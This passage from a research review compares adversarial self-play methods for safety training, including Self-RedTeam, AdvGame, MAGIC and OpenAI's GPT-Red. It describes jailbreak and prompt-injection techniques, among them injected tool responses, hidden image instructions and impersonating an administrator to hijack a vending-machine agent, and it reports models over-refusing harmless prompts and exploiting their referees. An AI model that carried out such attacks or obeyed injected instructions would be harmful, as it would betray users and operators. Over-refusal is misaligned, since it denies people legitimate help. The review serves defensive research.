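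Much of the lost quality seems to come from the reasoning format rather than the game, since the models that played without written reasoning lost far less. Without reasoning, though, Llama refused harmless requests far too often. The success rate of disguised attacks fell to 2.4%, but the model answered only 53% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, down from 98% before training. It answered 85% with reasoning, and 94% with both reasoning and the supervised examples.

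Self-play took 44–47% longer than training on fixed attacks but needed no more memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, self-play took about 2 hours 14 minutes, compared with 1 hour 33 minutes for fixed attacks. Most of the extra time went on the additional prompts the attacker wrote.

### Replaying past failures

Self-RedTeam uses each batch of rounds once and then discards it. An attack that worked early may not come up again for a long time, so the defender could forget how to handle it or never learn to. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory for such attacks to a similar game.

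Again one model plays both roles, but here the referee is a language model that scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. The rewards are

$$r^{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4}, \qquad r^{\text{def}} = \frac{5 - \text{score}}{4}$$

so an answer with a score of 2 earns the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The two always add up to 1. Unlike Self-RedTeam's referee, this one gives full marks to an answer that steers the user somewhere safe without refusing.

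When either reward falls below a threshold, the program stores the failure. If the defender did badly, it keeps the attack prompt. If the attacker did badly, it keeps the harmful goal that the attacker had to work from. Later batches include some of these stored items, and the program chooses them by a priority score:

$$(1 - \bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the pool, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is larger for items on which the model still does badly, and the second is larger for items the program has rarely replayed. In a pool of 1,000 items with $c = 0.5$, a complete failure that the program has replayed nine times scores about 1.42. A milder failure with a reward of 0.25 and no replays scores about 2.06,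 so the program replays it first. After each replay, the program updates the item's reward and removes the item if the reward has reached the threshold.

Wang and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful goals and then measured attack success with parts of the method missing. The table averages their figures over six kinds of attack:

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
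| No safety training added | 77.7% | 68.4% | 74.9% |
| Self-play without replay | 5.1% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Replay without the priority score | 4.2% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Full method | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5.3% |

Self-play accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Replay then eliminates more than half of the remaining successful attacks for Qwen and Llama, and about a fifth for Mistral. For Qwen and Llama, most of that reduction comes from using the priority score to choose which failures to replay, since replay without it helped only a little. With MART, the slower method of alternating attack and retraining, 12.9% of attacks on Qwen still succeeded in the same tests. Results for a fourth model, Vicuna-7B, are harder to trust because the paper gives both 5.1% and 10.1% for the same attack on the same version.

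These rates aren't comparable with Self-RedTeam's, although they look far better. Before any added training, DAN attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 92% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests but 39% in Liu and colleagues'. The choice of prompts and judge can evidently affect the results more than many differences between training methods do.

Wang and colleagues' game also starts only from harmful goals, so a defender could get full reward by refusing everything. On a test of over-refusal, their models refused 24–25% of safe prompts. Four other defences did worse, at 28–36%, but the comparison omits the original models, so it doesn't show how much of the over-refusal the training caused. General ability fell more than in Self-RedTeam. Qwen dropped from 79.5% to 72.6% on MMLU, and Llama from 84.5% to 75.3% on a set of school mathematics problems.

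The model's attacks became strong enough to be a risk in themselves. They succeeded 59% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o, slightly above the 57.5% for Jailbreak-R1, a system built specifically to write jailbreaks.

Wang and colleagues also tested the game without a shared model, and average attack success rose to 6.2% for Qwen, 5.9% for Llama and 8.0% for Mistral. This supports using one model for both roles, at least in their set-up. However, *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports that the two roles' updates partly cancel when they share weights, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* trains two separate models.

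## Separate attacker and defender models with different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which a team at Meta released in December 2025, describes a method called AdvGame. As in Self-RedTeam, an attacker rewrites harmful and harmless seed prompts and a defender answers the results. But in AdvGame the two players have separate weights, and the attacker's reward is not simply the negative of the defender's.

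### Objections to shared weights and opposite rewards

The Meta team argues that sharing weights between attacker and defender mixes the two roles, so the model may learn to refuse to write attacks, as Llama often did in Self-RedTeam. They also argue that a model is unsafe to use as a defender if the right prompt can make it write harmful attacks. With separate weights, a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

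An attacker with its own weights can still refuse to write attacks. The ordinary Llama refused in AdvGame too, so AdvGame used an abliterated copy, with its tendency to refuse removed, as the attacker. This fix requires two models, because abliterating a single shared model would also remove the defender's tendency to refuse.

The objection to opposite rewards is that they would reward the attacker for making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame's defender should answer harmless requests directly and deflect harmful ones by engaging with the user and offering safe, related information. The referee's instructions for scoring deflection put unreadable text and a fully harmful answer in the same band, 0 to 2 out of 10. If the attacker earned the negative of that score, it would gain as much from unreadable text as from an explanation of how to build a bomb.

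AdvGame therefore swaps the two criteria:

| Seed | The defender earns reward for | The attacker earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Harmless | Compliance | Deflection |

A gibberish response is bad by both players' criteria because it neither deflects well nor complies. The attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse.

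With $s$ for the seed and $c$ for its class, the two objectives are

$$\max_{\pi_A}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_A(c,s,y_A,y_D)\big] - \beta \cdot \text{drift}_A, \qquad \max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_D(c,s,y_A,y_D)\big] - \beta \cdot \text{drift}_D$$

Each drift term measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The game is not zero-sum, because $R_A$ does not equal $-R_D$.

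The gibberish problem may not affect Self-RedTeam, whose classifier checks whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Gibberish is probably neither, so it would earn the attacker 0 on a harmful prompt and −2 on a harmless one, while a harmful answer to a harmful prompt would earn 2. Whether opposite rewards encourage gibberish therefore depends on the referee. The Meta team argues that a zero-sum game would produce a weak defender, but it didn't report testing a zero-sum version of AdvGame.

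### Comparing two answers at a time

Language models are poor at scoring answers accurately on an absolute scale, because a 7 in one conversation may mean the same as a 5 in another. They are better at picking the better of two answers. AdvGame's referee therefore compares two answers side by side, and training uses only its choice. The referee is itself a language model, with 32 billion parameters in the Qwen experiments and 70 billion in the Llama ones, so no person judges the rounds.

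One training step works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two prompts from the same seed, and the referee checks that each keeps the seed's meaning.
2. The defender sees only the prompts and writes two answers to each faithful one. The referee picks the better answer to each prompt by the defender's criterion.
3. The referee compares the two prompts by looking at those better answers, this time using the attacker's criterion. If only one prompt was faithful, it wins automatically.
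4. Both models update, so that the winning prompt and answers become more likely and the losing ones less likely.

Suppose the seed is a question about which websites sell alcohol to minors. The attacker writes one prompt as a market researcher and another as a worried parent. If the defender's better answer to the researcher names a website but its better answer to the parent doesn't, the researcher prompt wins. Judging prompts by the defender's better answers makes the attacker practise against a slightly stronger opponent than the current defender.

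The updates use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without training a separate reward model. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, the defender pays a penalty of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_D(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_D(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. This is the penalty used to train reward models, except that an answer's score now depends on how much likelier the answer has become since training began. At the start both scores are zero and the penalty is 0.69. Once the winning answer has become 20 times likelier and the losing one 20 times less likely, the penalty is 0.44. The attacker pays the same kind of penalty on its two prompts.

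AdvGame generates the practice prompts and answers with a running average of each model's recent weights, rather than its latest weights. Averaging smooths out sudden changes in behaviour.

### How AdvGame performed

The Meta team compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o to judge whether answers were harmful. The first four rows below give attack success rates, where lower is better. The last two give scores for avoiding over-refusal and for general usefulness, where higher is better. In Arena-Hard, a model judges answers to difficult user requests.

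| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, disguised | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
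| Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5% | 52.2% | 61.3% | 33.6% | 13.6% | 41.0% |

AdvGame made Qwen much safer with few downsides, although WildJailbreak supplied both test prompts and the training seeds. The Llama results are more mixed. DAN attacks still succeeded 42% of the time, and the model stopped answering about 30% of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The team thinks the Llama attacker was too weak to write enough of these harmless prompts for the defender to train on.

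The Llama comparison is probably also unfair to Self-RedTeam, so the Qwen comparison is the better guide. For Qwen, the team tested the models that Liu and colleagues had released, but for Llama it trained its own copy from their public code. That copy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.1%, down from 29.9% for the original model, while Liu and colleagues' recommended version had lost only about three points.

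The team also ran attacks that adapt to each defender. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise a readable prompt until it works. PAIR succeeded on 45.0% of test requests against the original Qwen, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame, and TAP's results were similar. But greedy coordinate gradient, which searches for odd strings of text, succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's attacker writes readable prompts, so its defender gets no practice against such strings.

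The team then used the trained attacker on its own. It wrote ten prompts for each request, and the team counted a success if any of them worked. The attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen, 40.9% against Self-RedTeam's Qwen and 11.3% against AdvGame's own Qwen defender. It did better than PAIR and TAP against the original Qwen, but worse than both against the original Llama, where its success rate was 34.4%. The team calls the attacker a general-purpose red-teaming tool, although these results cover only versions of Qwen and Llama.

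### Whether separate weights make the difference

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its referee and its learning method as well as its weights and rewards. The team tested some of these changes on Qwen, and the attack success rates suggest that the learning method mattered a great deal:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns the format but not how to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
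| Referee scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of recent weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame trained with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

Without the averaging, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests, even though its attacker and defender still had separate weights and different rewards. Stopping the attacker from improving hurt much less, roughly doubling the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but hardly changing it on HarmBench. Much of AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come from how the defender learns from each round, and less of it from facing an attacker that keeps improving.

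The version with separate scoring earned higher rewards during training than the version with side-by-side comparisons, yet it was less safe and less useful on the final tests. The team takes this as a sign that the models had learned to exploit the referee.

The version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses absolute scores, is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It was safer on all three tests, but by only two points on HarmBench. Because it changes both the weights and the rewards, we can't tell which of them helped.

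Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, give the attacker and defender separate weights but keep their rewards for safety opposed. They argue that training one model for two opposing roles inevitably creates gradient conflicts, in which the update for one role works against the other's. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, give the same reason for MAGIC's design. But Wen and colleagues don't measure such conflicts or test a version with shared weights.

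MAGIC's attacker first undergoes supervised training on 20 ways of rewriting harmful requests, because Llama without this training often refused the task. The attacker and defender then take turns training, each against a frozen opponent. The rewards for harm and refusal closely follow Self-RedTeam's.

On WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, attacks succeeded 70.1% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% against the version trained with Self-RedTeam and 19.8% against the version trained with MAGIC. The MAGIC version still answered 96.8% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell only from 33.7% to 33.2%. These results count against the Meta team's general argument, because the defender remained useful even though the game was zero-sum for safety.

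These tests are weaker evidence that MAGIC is better than Self-RedTeam. Wen and colleagues used the same classifier, Qwen3Guard, to judge both the training and the tests, which may favour a model trained on its judgments. When GPT-4o judged attacks that adapted to each defender, MAGIC's lead was smaller. PAIR succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam, while TAP succeeded 35.6% of the time against MAGIC and 40.0% against Self-RedTeam. Wen and colleagues also copied Self-RedTeam's Llama figures from its paper instead of rerunning the tests.

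In MAGIC's experiment, training the attacker along with the defender mainly made the defender less inclined to refuse harmless requests. A defender trained against a frozen attacker unexpectedly resisted WildJailbreak's attacks better than the full method's defender did, with 12.7% succeeding. But it answered only 81.2% of harmless questions on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

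One practical argument for Self-RedTeam is that it doesn't need a second model. The Meta team accepts that training two models together necessarily takes more computation than training one, and its own runs used 16 high-end Nvidia H200 chips for up to 48 hours. Liu and colleagues also report that rescaling the rewards separately for each role was particularly important, which suggests that some of the trouble with shared weights comes from poorly scaled updates and can be fixed.

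Wang and colleagues still provide the most direct comparison. Their own game worked better with a shared model, although *Reflections and Fragments* found some conflict between the two roles' updates. Neither AdvGame nor MAGIC includes a test that changes only whether the roles share weights, so their results show that two-model games can work well, but not that separating the models makes the defender safer. Separation has clearer practical advantages, since developers can start the attacker from a model that doesn't refuse and don't have to release the attacker.

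### Opponents that look for any weakness

Researchers were already training separate attackers and defenders in 2024. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, described a broader game in which the attacker looks for any prompt that the defender handles badly, harmful or not:

$$\max_{\pi_D}\min_{\pi_A}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D) - R_{\text{div}}(y_A)\big]$$

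Here $r$ scores the defender's answer, and $R_{\text{div}}$ is higher for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning. The attacker is trained to minimize the total. Suppose the answer to one prompt scores 0.4 and the prompt has a novelty score of 0.1, while the answer to another scores 0.5 and that prompt has a novelty score of 0.3. The totals are $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$ and $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, so the second prompt is better for the attacker, even though the defender answered it slightly better.

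In principle $r$ could measure the quality of a mathematical proof or a cookery tip. In their experiments, though, Zheng and colleagues used it only for safety, with a classifier as referee, and left helpfulness and mathematics to future work. They trained the defender for 200 steps, then the attacker for 400, and repeated the cycle. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded on three public test sets was as follows:

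| Defender's training | Anthropic's attack prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed prompts | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Game without the novelty reward | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
| Game with the novelty reward | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% |

A learning attacker alone improved little on ordinary reinforcement learning, because it tended to write highly toxic prompts that all followed one pattern. Adding the novelty reward cut attack success by roughly another third to a half.

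The attacker also became more effective against other models. Zheng and colleagues had it rewrite Anthropic's attack prompts and tested the rewrites on Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and a third model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The original prompts succeeded 15.9% of the time on average. Rewrites succeeded 37.7% of the time when the attacker had trained against a fixed defender, 45.1% when it had trained in the game, and 48.6% when the game included the novelty reward. With a fixed defender, the novelty reward lowered the attacker's success to 33.6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the attacker beat the fixed defender too easily to learn prompts that were both varied and strong.

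In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used a gentler opponent to improve general usefulness. In their method, eva, a "creator" chooses and rewrites prompts for a "solver" to answer. The creator looks for prompts with high regret, which is the gap between the score of the best possible answer and the score of the solver's answer. If it looked only for low scores, it could ask impossible questions, which would teach the solver nothing. An impossible question has low regret because even the best possible answer would score poorly.

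Nobody knows the best possible answer to most prompts, so eva estimates regret from several of the solver's own answers. For training in large batches, the creator gives each prompt $x$ the weight

$$\text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i)$$

and chooses prompts with probability proportional to their weights. When the solver learns continuously, eva subtracts the average score instead of the lowest. With three prompts and four answers to each, a selection might look like this:

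| Prompt | Scores of the solver's answers | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Sometimes answered well | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 | 70% |
| Too hard | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.2 | 20% |

If Zheng's attacker ignored novelty, it would choose the hardest prompt, because the answers to that prompt score only 0.1 on average. The creator in eva favours the middle one, which the solver sometimes answers well but often doesn't. It then writes variations on the chosen prompts, and the solver trains on those. Ye and colleagues avoided training the creator directly to maximise regret because that can be unstable.

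Ye and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B, using a reward model as a proxy for human preferences. Adding eva raised the model's Arena-Hard win rate from 51.6% to 60.1% with DPO, and from 52.6% to 62.4% with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates new answers as it trains. Neither gain required extra human-written prompts, and they found the continuous version of eva comparable to ordinary training on six times as many human-written prompts.

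The selection rule is good at finding what a model is ready to learn, but in safety training it can miss the attacks that beat the model most reliably. If a jailbreak works every time, the solver's answers to it may all receive the same low score. The gap is then zero, and the creator never selects that prompt. A jailbreak that works half the time produces a wide gap, so the creator selects it often.

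## One attacker against many defenders: GPT-Red

The games in the previous section trained fairly small open models, and their attackers wrote prompts for a chatbot. OpenAI applied the same idea to its commercial models, which also read email, browse the web and run code. Its attacker, GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained mainly on prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues say the training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run that any developer has documented. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Climbing the Hill* that OpenAI hasn't released the details of the training recipe either, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments.

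### What the attacker may see and change

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a hotel, and the agent searches the web. GPT-Red can replace one of the search results, but it can't change the user's request, the other results or the way the search tool works. In general, it can alter one tool response (the text an agent gets back when it uses a tool) or a small set of unimportant files. It can't edit files that hold the user's standing instructions to the agent, because a realistic outsider couldn't edit those either.

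GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of whatever it is about to alter. It also gets a limited number of practice attempts on the defender. After an attempt, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and it often sees the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. Few real attackers would know that much about a commercial model.

Each round has a goal, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address, running an untrusted program or deleting a directory. Programs and language models check that each attack follows the rules, for instance that it has the length and format of a real tool response, and an invalid attack gets no reward. Without this check, GPT-Red could win by changing things that no real attacker controls, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that can't happen. Wallace and colleagues judge the check highly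 effective, but they base this on reading examples and give no error rate.

### Practice within a round

The attacker in Self-RedTeam writes one prompt and gets one result. GPT-Red works more like a human tester. It writes a draft to a file, uses a tool to run the defender on it, reads the result and edits the file. It can also write short programs that produce many variations at once. It submits one final version when it judges the draft good enough or runs out of time.

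To measure how much an attacker gains from seeing the results of its earlier attempts, Wallace and colleagues took an attacker they hadn't trained for the game and gave it a fixed number of queries to the defender. In one condition, the attacker made each attempt from scratch. In the other, it saw the result of each attempt before making the next. The attacker found a working attack in more of the test cases when it saw the results, and the advantage was clearest when it had many queries.

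### The training loop

One round of GPT-Red's training has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, and gives GPT-Red a goal and the information that the rules allow.
3. GPT-Red practises on the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the practice attempts.
4. The program checks that the attack and the task are valid. If the attack isn't, GPT-Red's reward is zero.
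5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The referee works out a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

For indirect injections, GPT-Red earns its reward if a valid attack achieves the goal. The defender earns its reward only if it ignores the injected instruction and finishes the user's task. The two rewards are therefore not opposites. If the agent in the hotel example notices the planted instruction and stops working, neither GPT-Red nor the defender succeeds. Like the harmless prompts in Self-RedTeam, the requirement to finish the task stops the defender from winning by doing nothing.

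Direct injections are easier to referee. For example, the defender might have instructions never to reveal a PIN, and a program can search its answer for the digits. These rounds are often zero-sum. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it. Two filters prevent easy wins. GPT-Red gets no credit for a prompt that already contains the forbidden material and only requests something like a translation, or for a conversation that no plausible user would have.

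Programs and language models decide these rounds, so human judgement enters mostly through the rules and rubrics they apply. The attackers learned to exploit ambiguities in those rules.

### Turning ordinary tasks into adversarial ones

OpenAI already had many tasks for training agents to be useful. Wallace and colleagues made these tasks adversarial by letting GPT-Red intervene partway through. When the agent is about to read something that an outsider could have written, the program pauses the agent, lets GPT-Red change that content, and then lets the agent continue. In a programming task, for example, GPT-Red can edit a file that the agent will open.

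The same procedure works for web pages, emails, calendar entries and the output of almost any software function. In some tasks GPT-Red has an image generator and must hide its instruction in a picture, such as an advertisement on a web page or a scanned document. If the new picture replaces one that the defender needs, it must preserve the relevant facts so that the defender can still finish the task if it ignores the injection.

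Because OpenAI converts ordinary tasks into attack scenarios, it doesn't have to invent the scenarios one by one, and it gets more of them whenever it adds tasks. The defender also trains against attacks while doing the kind of work it will do after release.

### Why one defender was not enough

In OpenAI's preliminary runs, the attacker faced a single defender and often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Earlier attackers had the same problem, called mode collapse, but here the defender was learning too. A changing defender had made the attacks more varied in Self-RedTeam, but it wasn't enough to prevent mode collapse in these runs.

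Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, which they chose because they were good at resisting different kinds of attack. Suppose one defender ignores any message that claims special authority but trusts what looks like technical data, while another does the reverse. An attacker that relies on a single trick beats only one of them, but it can beat both if it first tests which defender it is facing and picks its attack to match.

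To see whether attackers learned to do this, the team trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that had beaten one defender against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring its attacks, but the experiment doesn't show how many kinds of attack it had learned. For the finished GPT-Red, which trained against a range of past models up to GPT-5.5, the team bases its claim of diversity on reading examples. A count of tactics like Liu and colleagues' would have been useful here.

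### Trained attackers and frozen ones

The clearest evidence for self-play comes from smaller experiments on direct injections. The attacker was an internal model without the usual training to refuse requests, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models. The team compared three attackers: a frozen model that wrote attacks without practice, a frozen model that could practise on the defender, and a model that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust on tests kept out of training.

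This agrees with Liu and colleagues' results and is more favourable to self-play than the AdvGame and MAGIC experiments. In those experiments, freezing the attacker's skill made less difference to safety or even improved it. The frozen attackers' starting skill may explain part of the disagreement, since OpenAI's were language models following instructions, while MAGIC's had already trained on ways of rewriting requests.

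During self-play, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach and recovered when the attacker found another. This could have meant that both sides were cycling through the same strategies, with the attacker forgetting old ones as it learned new ones. To check, the team tested saved copies of the attacker from different stages of training against saved copies of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every copy of the defender, including old ones. Attackers trained alone against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more prone to mode collapse.

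All of these results come from tasks built around rules set by a higher-priority message, where a program can often determine who won. Wallace and colleagues don't report the same comparison for indirect injections or jailbreaks.

### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

GPT-Red's best-known result is a comparison with human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios, but it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. The 84% and 13% figures come from OpenAI's post, while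 the paper shows the comparison as a chart.

Some of the gap between 13% and 84% comes from practice on the defender, not from GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, did about as well as the human attackers when it had a single attack and no practice. It did much better when it could practise, and GPT-Red did better still. Neither the paper nor the post gives the number of tries behind the human figure. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that GPT-Red is very good at finding a way to reach a given goal in a given scenario.

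The team also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers over Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to make the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order something worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine by posing as a trusted administrator. According to the post, OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested.

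This is the strongest evidence that GPT-Red's skill works outside its training tasks, although it comes from a single system, which the simulation closely resembled. In a further test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each made three attempts to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

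### How robust GPT-5.6 became

According to the post, OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6, the model it wanted to protect. GPT-5.6 trained on these injections alongside its ordinary tasks but took no part in GPT-Red's own training. For GPT-5.6, this was closer to training on a very large and varied set of attacks than to self-play, so how well it worked depends on how much of the range of possible attacks GPT-Red had learned to cover.

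OpenAI's main results for GPT-5.6 are as follows:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks kept out of training | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% | Paper |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the rebuilt competition | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded | Paper |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error | Paper |
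| Planted text that imitates the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) | Paper |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded | Post |
| Hardest direct-injection benchmark | One-sixth as many failures as OpenAI's best model four months earlier | Post |
| Several indirect-injection benchmarks for browsing and developer tools | Above 97% accuracy | Post |

The first row matters most because its tests were the hardest. The team measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks beat a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each type of task out of training, along with all tasks in which an agent writes and runs code. GPT-5.6 failed between 11% and almost 50% of the time, depending on the test. Some of the failures come from grading errors and ambiguous tasks, which prevent any model from reaching 100%.

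The first two headline numbers, 84% against GPT-5.1 and under 4% against GPT-5.6, measure different things, so they don't show a twentyfold improvement. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, while the 4% is an average over attempts. The paper reports that this average declined steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 at about 3.8% and notes that a sizable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 54% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so the true figure could be lower. OpenAI also ran the test without the monitoring and other safeguards that surround its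 products, so the products would be harder to attack than the test suggests.

None of these comparisons isolates GPT-Red's contribution. That would require a second GPT-5.6 trained the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI reports no such model. GPT-5.1 is several releases older and differs in many other ways. The models in between had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post. OpenAI was also using related methods in its products by then. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes automated red teaming with reinforcement learning for the company's browser agent.

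There is even less evidence on over-refusal. Wallace and colleagues say they test for it but give no results. In the post, OpenAI claims that normal capabilities are unaffected and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests, but it gives no figures either. There is some reason to believe this, because the defenders in GPT-Red's game had to finish their tasks to earn a reward. But AdvGame also rewarded its defender for being helpful, and its Llama model still stopped answering many harmless prompts. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 avoided that problem.

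OpenAI also ran every test in the table, and GPT-Red supplied both the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 and most of those used to test it. If GPT-Red never tries a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 doesn't learn to resist it and the tests don't reveal the gap. The human attacks from the competition are independent of GPT-Red, but they were written in 2025 against older models. The competitors had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6, so a perfect score against these attacks is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust.

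Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has trained less on images, on attacks spread over several turns and on jailbreaks. The results above are about prompt injection and provide little evidence about whether GPT-5.6 can be talked into giving dangerous help. To test that, OpenAI relied on human experts, outside testers and an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests, according to the system card published with GPT-5.6. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

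### What outside researchers found

The post's figures are for Sol, one of several versions of GPT-5.6. Yin and colleagues trained their own attacker, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases. It succeeded on 69.6% of single attempts against the Luna version and 18.3% against the Terra version. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

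The same attacker did far worse against Sol, succeeding 2.9% of the time on one attempt and 7.3% within ten. It hadn't trained against Sol, and an attacker that had would probably do better. Even so, this independently supports OpenAI's claim that Sol is hard to hijack. The results for Luna show that buyers can't assume the same of every GPT-5.6 model. Yin and colleagues set the models to a medium level of reasoning, while OpenAI used a high one, which may affect the comparison.

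Yin and colleagues also tried two older ways of training an attacker directly against Luna and Terra, and both scored 0%. A developer who used only those methods would have concluded that Luna was secure, even though a better attacker could beat it in nearly every case.

In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the attacker's goal instead of its skill. Most tests of prompt injection use goals unrelated to the user's request, but here the attacker aimed for an answer close to the correct one. For example, if a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., the injection tries to get the assistant to write an otherwise correct announcement that gives the time as 11 a.m. The team prepared the attacks in advance, used the same ones for every model and ignored any error that a model also made without an attack.

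On AgentDojo, another benchmark of agent tasks, the results for GPT-5.6 Sol were:

| Attacker's goal | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal from the original benchmark | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Subtly wrong result | 13.7% | 32.4% |

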